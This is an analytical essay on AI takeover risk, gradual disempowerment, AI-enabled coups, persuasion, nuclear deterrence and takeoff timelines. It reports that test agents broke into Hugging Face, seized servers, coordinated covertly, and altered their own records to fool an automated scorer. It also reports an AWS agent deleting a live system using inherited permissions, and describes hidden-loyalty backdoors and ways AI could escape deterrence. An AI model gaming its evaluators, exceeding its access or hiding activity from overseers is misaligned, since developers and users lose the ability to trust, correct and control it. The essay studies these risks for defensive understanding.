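In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent's task was to extract a hidden piece of text from a program by exploiting one particular weakness. OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and many tasks were probably impossible.

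OpenAI let two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

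The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information that would help them fool an automated scorer, not to get the answers. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they had read a paper on the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

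Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 participants gave in their recorded reasoning. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

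The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Their analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts are more useful as a guide to the main motive than as exact measurements.

The incident supports part of the instrumental-goal argument. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, credentials and other things that might help the group. They gained control of servers at Hugging Face and, by 19 July, of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI also found that probing of hidden files and system settings had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced it. This fits the idea that models can learn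 to seek access because doing so has worked before.

Nearly everything the agents sought was meant to help them pass a test, so their behavior is not evidence of a bid for lasting control. OpenAI reported no attempt by the agents to copy their model out of the company or to keep themselves running after the evaluation. Several took part in experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and that it asked only for a simulation whenever it issued a destructive command to the cloud service. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often tried to evade automated checks but showed only rare and weak signs of wanting to deceive people.

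That is little evidence of what the same agents would do with a different aim. The investigation did not cover whether they would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances. Many recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but none tried to alert a human. At least 96 agents altered parts of their own records, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the scorer. An AI that wanted to hide from its developer could use the same method.

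One of OpenAI's teams had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but those who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp their significance. OpenAI stopped the runs only after an alert on 19 July. It says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, and that the safeguards around its public products make such behaviour over 100 times less likely. The company could still shut the agents down because they had depended on its chips throughout.

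But their project had already outlasted individual agents. The agent that set up the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. That second agent then directed hundreds of others. The group could keep pursuing an aim for days even if no agent cared about its own survival.

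## How people could hand over decisions and infrastructure

Companies and governments may willingly give AI systems the kind of access that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had to steal. They may do this one task at a time, because the systems work faster and cost less than people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could permanently lose influence this way, even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system plots to take power.

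### Why institutions serve people

Economies and governments do roughly what people want partly because people steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another reason is that institutions can't run without people, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more, though it is less visible. About 60 per cent of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumers buy about 70 per cent of that output. A coffee company has to please its customers, who have money because other employers need their work.

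A state needs people's taxes, so it gains when they are educated and productive. It also needs officials, who use their own judgement when they apply the law. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Where the state needs people less, as in the oil states Binder mentions, they tend to have less influence, partly because the government can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich.

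If AI did most of the work, every government could end up like an oil state, with its revenue coming from the profits of AI companies. It could use AI to watch the population, stop protests before they started and interpret the law. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones meant, and the state would have much less to lose by ignoring voters than it does now. Kulveit argues in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* that civilisation serves people mostly because they are useful to its institutions, so we should expect it to serve them less once human thinking is no longer useful.

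Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, a belief could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

People could hand over decisions and infrastructure to AI even if nobody wants that outcome. Suppose two shipping companies use equally good AI, and one lets it choose suppliers and prices while the other has a manager approve each choice. If the AI's decisions are usually better than the manager's and always faster, the second company loses business until it stops requiring approval or closes. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on states that compete in defence and economic growth. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill they expect AI to take over, so the skill may start to disappear before AI can fully replace it.

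*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how handing decisions to AI could become irreversible. Institutions come to treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People then get less practice at judging decisions and become less able to challenge them. This could begin well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will lose out first to teams of people with AI assistants, whose work might express different values than if people had done it by themselves.

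Taxing AI to pay everyone an income would support people financially, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. People could be comfortable and still have no influence. Sienicki and Sienicki would call this loss of influence permanent only if people had also lost every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence alone doesn't meet that condition. For example, modern cities depend completely on electricity, but courts and governments can still give orders to power companies.

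### Who would still hold power

In his reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that wages would disappear but denies that people would become economically powerless, because they would still own the companies, land and chips. They would receive the income from these and could have AI invest it. If AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and a government could tax anything left over. People with money would also decide which films, books and ideas were worth producing.

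This protects owners, and Davidson agrees that wealth would become highly concentrated, but he doubts that the people at the top would then lose power too. Only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems were truthful, they would learn that they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a way to stop it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks that a gradual process leaves time to respond, and that letting AI decide could be an improvement if it shares people's aims and has better judgement.

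Ownership protects people only as long as a state enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but that would no longer be possible once nobody needed human labour. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AI systems with property of their own would respect people's property too, because seizing it might upset capital markets in general. That incentive would fail if AI systems found a way to take what people own without making their own property less secure.

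Formal authority can also outlast real power. The British tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, though the King has no say in how the government spends it. But British kings lost much of their power through civil war, execution and deposition, so the example fits an open struggle better than a quiet handover.

Davidson's reply is strongest against the claim that everyone would lose power. It is much less reassuring for a citizen who owns nothing, and it suggests that delegation would more likely end with a small group ruling through AI.

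### Coups that need few people

Anyone who tries to seize a state today needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace officials, police and eventually soldiers with AI systems that obey him instead of the law. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty, so that it passed its tests and worked normally in a ministry or an army until it could help that person seize power. Or a few people at an AI company could keep the strongest model to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

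Some of these plots would be easier to notice than others. A parliament could see a president replacing the army with machines and object while it still had human soldiers to call on. A hidden loyalty might leave no visible sign, and a model that helped train its successors could pass the loyalty on to them. Exclusive access could begin as ordinary business, since frontier developers already use new models internally before selling them. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, check them for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most powerful systems among several bodies that can watch one another.

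Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup requires someone to plan it, but the plan would be simpler if people had already delegated work to AI. If a country had automated its police, for example, a plotter would only need to change who controlled the systems.

A misaligned AI could reach the same position. A model that secretly serves its own aims looks from the outside just like one that secretly serves a person, because both behave well in tests and wait for a chance to act. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that a plotter couldn't easily use people to control the AI during the seizure, so there might be nobody left to stop it if it had other aims. Even without a plot, an AI that already ran the ministries and the payment system could take control just by no longer following instructions at a time when nobody could do the work without it.

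### Who can override a cloud provider's agents

Whether people could take control back depends on how each system works. For example, a cloud provider rents computers to other organisations. Its engineers change the service by sending commands, and the provider's software carries out a command if the sender's account has permission. An AI agent using an engineer's account can send the same commands as the engineer, unless someone has restricted the agent further. Software has long handled routine jobs such as moving work off a broken machine, but agents can also decide which change to make.

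In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let an agent called Kiro change a system that customers in mainland China used to track their costs. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, which draws on a Financial Times report, says the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. According to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026), the agent normally needed two people's approval, but it had inherited its operator's elevated permissions, and a configuration error had widened them further.

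Amazon disputes this account. In a statement that TechTarget quotes, it blamed a misconfigured role (a wrongly set list of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing the commands. It now requires a colleague's review before granting access to live systems. Amazon's shopping business also had outages, and Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for a March meeting listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Junior and mid-level engineers must now get a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

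Amazon's explanation is plausible but not very reassuring. If Tech Newsday is right, the company already required two people to approve changes, but the agent's permissions let it proceed without their approval. Such a rule offers little protection unless the software enforces it.

Approval also becomes more expensive as agents do more. If agents proposed 1,000 changes a day and a senior engineer needed 15 minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 250 hours, the full working day of about 31 engineers. A company that didn't want to pay for that many engineers could have another AI do the checking, or let its engineers approve changes they had barely read.

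People also lose practice when agents do their work. If ten engineers each fix 20 failures a year and agents take over 95 per cent of them, each engineer is left with one, probably among the hardest. After a few years, the company might still have the legal right to switch the agents off but have nobody who could run the service without them. To keep that ability, it would need backups, an off switch that the agents can't alter, and staff who regularly practise running the service by hand. All of this costs money, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

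Grid operators use AI more cautiously. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes software that gives human staff forecasts and recommendations to help them decide faster. But CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can leave people with less understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. If staff accepted every recommendation for years, they would still have formal authority, but the software would in effect be making most of the decisions.

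### Influence over the people who decide

An AI system with no permissions could still influence the people who have them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for the same British policies in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows the average shift compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

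| Persuader | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI (average of two experiments) | 13.9 points |

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it can write. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

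In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers by 7. But when participants rated the policies again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a follow-up on donations found no detectable effect.

These participants had all agreed to a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive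 conversation. Treating support for the policy as a vote, Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden campaign moved it by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and that the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

In its hidden campaign, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The brief mentions also had little effect. Even among people who received at least one, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

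A company would therefore struggle to steer a whole electorate secretly through its chatbot, at least by changing the chatbot's instructions. Training a model to persuade might work better, but Velez and colleagues did not try that. The results are less reassuring about officials. Neither experiment tested advice to people in power, and a minister who asks an AI system for advice on a law raises the subject herself and may discuss it at length, which gives the chatbot an opportunity to persuade her. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies that build persuasive AI could gain influence even if everyone can use it, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for.

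### Slow adoption and outside checks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not expect a rapid handover. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, since a system that makes unpredictable mistakes is a bad product. They expect much of people's work to become supervising AI.

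Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including feedback that worsens the loss of control but omitting feedback that would limit it. People organise against a technology they see as a threat, and Jedlička expects major social conflict well before AI could take over their institutions. Amazon is a small example of an institution adapting. After the outages, it introduced approval rules that gave people more control over what its agents could change.

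If agents run a service well for years while its engineers forget how to, there is no outage to alert anyone and no obvious reason to intervene. AI adoption is very uneven. Courts and hospitals may take decades, but AI already does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with little supervision. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit what an AI or its owner could control, but it would do little to stop a few people from keeping a powerful model to themselves.

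Outside audits could help with that. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before the standards are final. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the commitments are voluntary.

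Auditors would find some problems much more easily than others. Velez and colleagues suggest sending a public chatbot the same political questions every week to see whether its answers change. But if a model acted on a hidden loyalty in one conversation out of a million, an auditor who tried 10,000 at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. The auditor would also have to inspect the training data, find out who had changed the model, and learn how the company's leaders used systems that nobody else had.

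The public would learn of a problem only if the company let the auditor publish it, and Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence. An auditor also can't make a company stop, so a board, a court or a government would have to do that while it still had the power to.

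## When an advantage becomes decisive

An advantage becomes decisive when nobody can enforce limits on the company, state or AI system that holds it. A company has reached this point, for example, if nobody can enforce a court order against it. Writers disagree about how much power that takes.

### Where to set the threshold

Bostrom's standard of complete world domination describes an outcome, so it is hard to tell in advance who meets it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes an easier test to apply. An actor has a decisive advantage if it alone can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has while it continues to develop its own. It must also plausibly have the political will to do this. An actor that met both conditions would eventually dominate because nobody else could catch up.

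Whether an advantage is decisive depends partly on who holds it, because the test requires that the actor be willing to use it. A terrorist group might be willing to release a disease that killed 99 per cent of humanity, but a democracy would not, so the same weapon could give the group a decisive advantage and be useless to the democracy. If countries pooled their AI research in one international project and severely punished any that broke away, the project's leaders would also pass the test, though few people would call this conquest.

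Some advantages last only as long as they stay secret. A state can announce that it has nuclear weapons and use them as a threat. But if an AI company secretly built an army of drones, its government would presumably seize them once it found out. The company therefore couldn't use the drones as a threat and could gain from them only by attacking. For this reason, the essay argues that secret capabilities are likely to do more harm than public ones.

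An AI could also do enormous damage without being dominant by any definition. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to threaten human society with catastrophe, meaning serious worldwide harm and at least ten million deaths. An AI might gain this advantage through a few dangerous skills, such as hacking or manipulating people, even if it were mediocre at everything else.

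An AI might also attack long before it was likely to win. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of taking over today and would have a 40 per cent chance in a year, but there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival AI will move first. Waiting would reduce its chance to 8 per cent, so it does better to act now, though it will probably fail. These numbers are invented to illustrate Sotala's reasoning. A failed attempt could still kill millions of people, and the turmoil might leave institutions less able to deal with the next one. Sotala's threshold is therefore right for judging danger. The stricter test is better for judging whether power has become irreversible, because people could survive a major attack and regain control.

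### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it never turned that lead into domination. One reason is that its atomic forces were weak. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a historical study of the period, the United States had 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. From 1946 until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and in 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year and ordered a simulated attack, no crew hit its target.

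The Soviet Union also had a far larger army in Europe, which American planners thought could overrun the continent in about six months. In May 1949, a committee appointed by the American military chiefs reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country, as the historian David Holloway recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The war plan adopted that December assumed that land campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945 would decide the outcome.

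American leaders were also reluctant to strike first. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but its supporters tended to be cryptic about it because it went against a powerful American ideal of never striking first. President Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union.

The monopoly made Stalin more careful. Soviet troops left Iran in 1946, and when American planes supplied Berlin despite the Soviet blockade of 1948, he accepted defeat rather than escalate. But he had blockaded the city when he had no bomb. According to Holloway, the bomb encouraged Soviet caution but also made Stalin less willing to compromise, for fear of looking easy to intimidate. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. It succeeded several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

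So the United States failed the stricter test on both counts. It could have stopped the Soviet programme only by winning a war that its own planners expected to be long, and it didn't want to start one. A leader in AI could likewise have superior technology but too few forces to use it. The precedent is weaker if the technology also makes up for that shortage. Atomic bombs didn't help the United States build bombers, but advanced AI might design the weapons, run the factories and plan the campaign.

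### What it would take to defeat a second strike

Since the late 1950s, a leading country has also had to contend with rivals that have a second-strike capability, meaning they can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Attacking such a rival is suicidal, so even a far stronger country has to respect the interests that rival cares about most. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet can rarely make North Korea do anything it strongly opposes. That gap is about ten times the one Sytsma used as a benchmark for extreme economic dominance.

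*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates when a first strike would be worth the risk. Let π be the probability that the attack destroys all of the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. The attacker breaks even if victory is worth

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

The probability π falls quickly as the number of hidden weapons rises. The table leaves out I and assumes that the attacker's chance of finding each weapon doesn't depend on whether it finds the others:

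| Hidden weapons | Chance of finding each | Chance of finding all | Victory must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 0.67 × D |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 0.11 × D |
| 100 | 95% | 0.6% | 168 × D |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 1.7 × D |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.11 × D |

AI that raised the chance of finding each weapon from 95 to 99.9 per cent would therefore change the calculation completely, though a defender could undo much of the gain by hiding more weapons. The calculation also treats any retaliation as equally disastrous. Most academic theorists of deterrence roughly agree, but American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, an imperfect strike could look worthwhile sooner. But a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing just one submarine could mean losing far more than two cities.

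Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways to defeat a second strike. The most direct is to find and destroy every weapon. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors to look for submarines, and search satellite images for missile trucks much faster than human analysts. But the ocean is vast and noisy, and defenders have cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and netting over roads. Winter-Levy cites a study's forecast that missile submarines will remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. AI can also help defenders hide their weapons. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette, 2026), recommends that the American military use AI for deception, among other things.

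An attacker could also prevent retaliation by stopping the order from getting through. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems especially quickly. The American command system has more than 150 parts, though, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. An attacker also can't rehearse on the real network, because the rehearsal might look like the start of a war.

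The remaining way is to shoot down whatever the enemy manages to launch. A defence against Russia or China would have less than 30 minutes to track and destroy possibly hundreds of missiles, along with decoys that cost far less than the interceptors. The United States is discussing a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

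Govind Pimpale (2026) replies in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that these defences and search systems are impractical mainly because they are expensive, and that AI could make them cheaper. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival had no comparable AI, the attacker would run out first.

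But the example needs a hundredfold saving, and Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold one by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. At the two space-launch companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up roughly 50 and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall to about half at the first company and about a third at the second. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale thinks much of it could, because most of the price of a specialised part covers design and testing.

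Whether the defender can adapt in time matters as much as cost. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the newest American missile submarine, which the navy began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. If AI packed decades of military research into a few years, a rival couldn't redesign its submarines fast enough to keep up, though it could still put up nets and decoys. The leader would have to build things too, and its rivals would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but they might not notice if it became much better at analysing intelligence it already had. The conditions for a decisive military advantage in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) include an extremely sudden leap in military capability and the ability to undermine nuclear deterrence. A leader only months ahead at today's pace would probably not meet either condition.

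Fear of such a leap could be dangerous even if the leap never came. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect that worried states would let more people order a launch, or set their weapons to fire automatically unless someone regularly stopped them. Both measures would protect the deterrent but make an accidental war more likely.

Goldstein and Salib argue that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if deterrence survives. It could still win wars in places that its rivals wouldn't risk a nuclear exchange to defend. They think if the United States lost the race, it could protect its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. That would be a large shift in power, but it would fall well short of the stricter test, because China couldn't stop American companies from developing better AI.

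### Power through hacking

Cyberattacks might let a leader avoid the nuclear problem. If it could shut down a rival's electricity, banks and armed forces at will, it might not need to destroy the rival's missiles. So far, states have rarely achieved anything on that scale. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, another RAND publication, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons: attackers can't confidently predict what an operation will do, secrecy rules hinder them, and a sophisticated attack needs more experts than they can assemble. The think tank CNAS (2025) notes that cyberattacks played a relatively modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that sophisticated ones take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour.

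AI agents could supply those hours. Sulmeyer expects them to make cyberattacks significantly more useful strategically, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts, and expects less change in the other two difficulties. Predicting the effects could remain hard because an attacker seldom knows the whole of a foreign network, and even a very capable agent can't easily fill in the missing information.

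The best-studied case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially gave only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it. On an index built from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months.

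Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is less clear. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations reported 262 per cent more serious flaws than in 2025. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more mainly because they searched more. In curl, software that other AI tools had already checked thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

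AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn reports that AISI couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which matter most for national power.

A jump of seven months is impressive for a single model, but probably too small to be decisive. Estimates available this year put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking, so others would soon have the same ability. Defenders can also use the model to repair their software before anyone attacks it, as Anthropic intended. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects attackers to gain the advantage in the near term, while Lennart Maschmeyer (2026) expects AI to favour defence because it is good at detection but poor at deception. Both could be right if attackers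 benefit first and defenders catch up. For now, a lead in hacking seems much more likely to provide a major advantage in Sotala's sense than a decisive one.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Rivals might act before they know how much a leader could do. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that saw another approaching AI dominance would sabotage its project. They argue that the expectation of sabotage would deter every major power from openly seeking dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

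The possible measures range from spying and covert sabotage to open attacks on data centres and, at the extreme, threats against targets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals observe their projects, to keep a limited attack from turning into a war. The model for observation is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed planes over one another's territory.

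According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a threat works only if there is a clear limit that rivals can monitor, and if they are able and willing to carry out the threat. Monitoring may be the hardest requirement. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show whether the machines inside are serving customers or automating research. Even with access to Anthropic's private data, METR disagreed with the company about how close Anthropic had come to its own threshold for acceleration. A foreign intelligence service would presumably know much less.

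Attacking a project would be easier than judging its progress. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* considers today's AI development quite vulnerable to both hacking and physical attack. But a single attack would only delay a project. If a rival's attacks destroyed two months of work in every six, a project that needed 16 months would take 24. The rival would have to keep finding new ways in as the project's staff learned from each attack. Copies of the model stored elsewhere would also survive. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only if it comes early, because once the lead is large enough, the leader already has the AI its rivals wanted to prevent.

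He also thinks direct attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* helps explain why a rival might attack anyway. In its model of an AI race, the follower gains no safety by waiting, because a leader that succeeds will dominate it completely, whereas in a nuclear standoff both sides survive if both wait.

That result depends on assuming complete domination. While a state trusts its submarines to survive, it can wait, and it has little reason to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres. If it comes to expect the loss of its deterrent, it has a strong reason to attack, and it may be badly informed and short of time. So the threat of sabotage is most credible when a crisis is already dangerous. The threat might keep the peace while the lead is small and visible to everyone, but it could well cause a war later.

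The threat would be more useful for getting an agreement. Pimpale doubts that a leader would sign a treaty to limit AI-based weapons, because only the follower would benefit. If the follower could repeatedly delay the leader's project, the leader would benefit from a treaty too. The treaty would still need inspections, because without them neither side could tell whether the other was complying.

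### When the opponent is an AI

A misaligned AI could escape nuclear deterrence without disabling any of its opponents' submarines. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* breaks mutual assured destruction into three assumptions: that leaders are able and willing to retaliate, that enough of their weapons survive, and that retaliation hurts the attacker in a way that matters to it. The third already fails for terrorists and dictators who don't care about their own lives or their citizens'. An AI has no citizens, and its copies might be running in several countries, including the one it attacked. To retaliate with nuclear weapons, a government would have to bomb its own territory or that of a country that had done nothing to it. It might also blame the wrong attacker, and two nuclear powers could go to war over something neither had done.

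An AI would still depend on chips and electricity, so people could threaten those instead. The threat would deter the AI only if it wanted to keep running more than it wanted whatever it hoped to gain. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, risked ending their own runs to help the others. The threat also wouldn't be credible if people couldn't find the AI's copies or do without the machines running them.

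Sabotage can destroy a training run whether or not the AI being trained fears it. But the threat of sabotage works by persuading the people in charge of a project to hold back, so it would work only while they were still in charge. If they didn't know that their AI had aims of its own, they would have no reason to shut it down, and a rival watching for a bid for power by a state could miss one by an AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* concedes that clear warnings do little to deter rogue regimes or extremists who acquire large numbers of chips. A misaligned AI would be similarly hard to deter.

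The restraints on human leaders might not apply to an AI either. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the American president that an AI system knows for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are. To strike first, the president would have to believe this and risk the country on a plan that nobody had tested. An AI acting for itself wouldn't need to convince a president, and it might have no moral objection to striking first. It would still be just as uncertain whether the plan would work.

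An AI would still need electricity and chips after a nuclear war. While people run the power stations and chip factories, such a war would probably destroy its supplies. That gives an AI with long-term aims a reason to avoid starting one, but the reason would weaken as robots took over the work.

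## How long the path to dominance could take

An AI that became superintelligent in a month might still have to wait years for robots to replace the people it relied on to run its power stations. Forecasts of takeoff often treat these two periods as one, so it helps to time them separately. The research clock measures the time from AI that can do AI research by itself to AI vastly better than people at almost everything. The control clock measures the time from then until that AI, or whoever directs it, controls the physical and political world.

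Many forecasts give only the date when AI will take over AI research. They don't estimate how long it would then take to become superintelligent or to gain control. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may mean by a "timeline", including the time until AI takes over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone can see that AI is in charge. The path to superintelligence and the path to control can also overlap, since people may give an AI power before it is superintelligent.

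### The older dispute

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog how quickly an AI could become dominant. Yudkowsky expected an AI to go from modest ability to overwhelming power in weeks or even hours. He pointed out that human brains follow much the same plan as chimpanzees' and are only a few times larger, yet people have built cities and rockets. A fairly small improvement in design might therefore bring an enormous gain in ability. An AI could also rewrite its own code, which brains never evolved to do, and each rewrite would help with the next. He thought a single project might find the crucial ideas first and get far ahead of everyone else.

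Yudkowsky thought an AI could gain control just as quickly. In an essay from the same period, he imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, emails DNA designs to laboratories that make them to order, and pays somebody to mix the results, or tricks them into it. The mixture builds tiny machines, which build better ones. He suggested that this might take about a week.

Hanson replied that innovation rarely works like this. Most progress, he argued, comes from many small advances across projects that buy, copy and build on one another's work. He thought AI would need a huge stock of specific knowledge, which no single project could gather faster than everyone else combined. He thought an economy run by machines might double in size every month or faster, but he expected much of the economy to speed up together. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a live debate between them in 2011, according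 to Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026).

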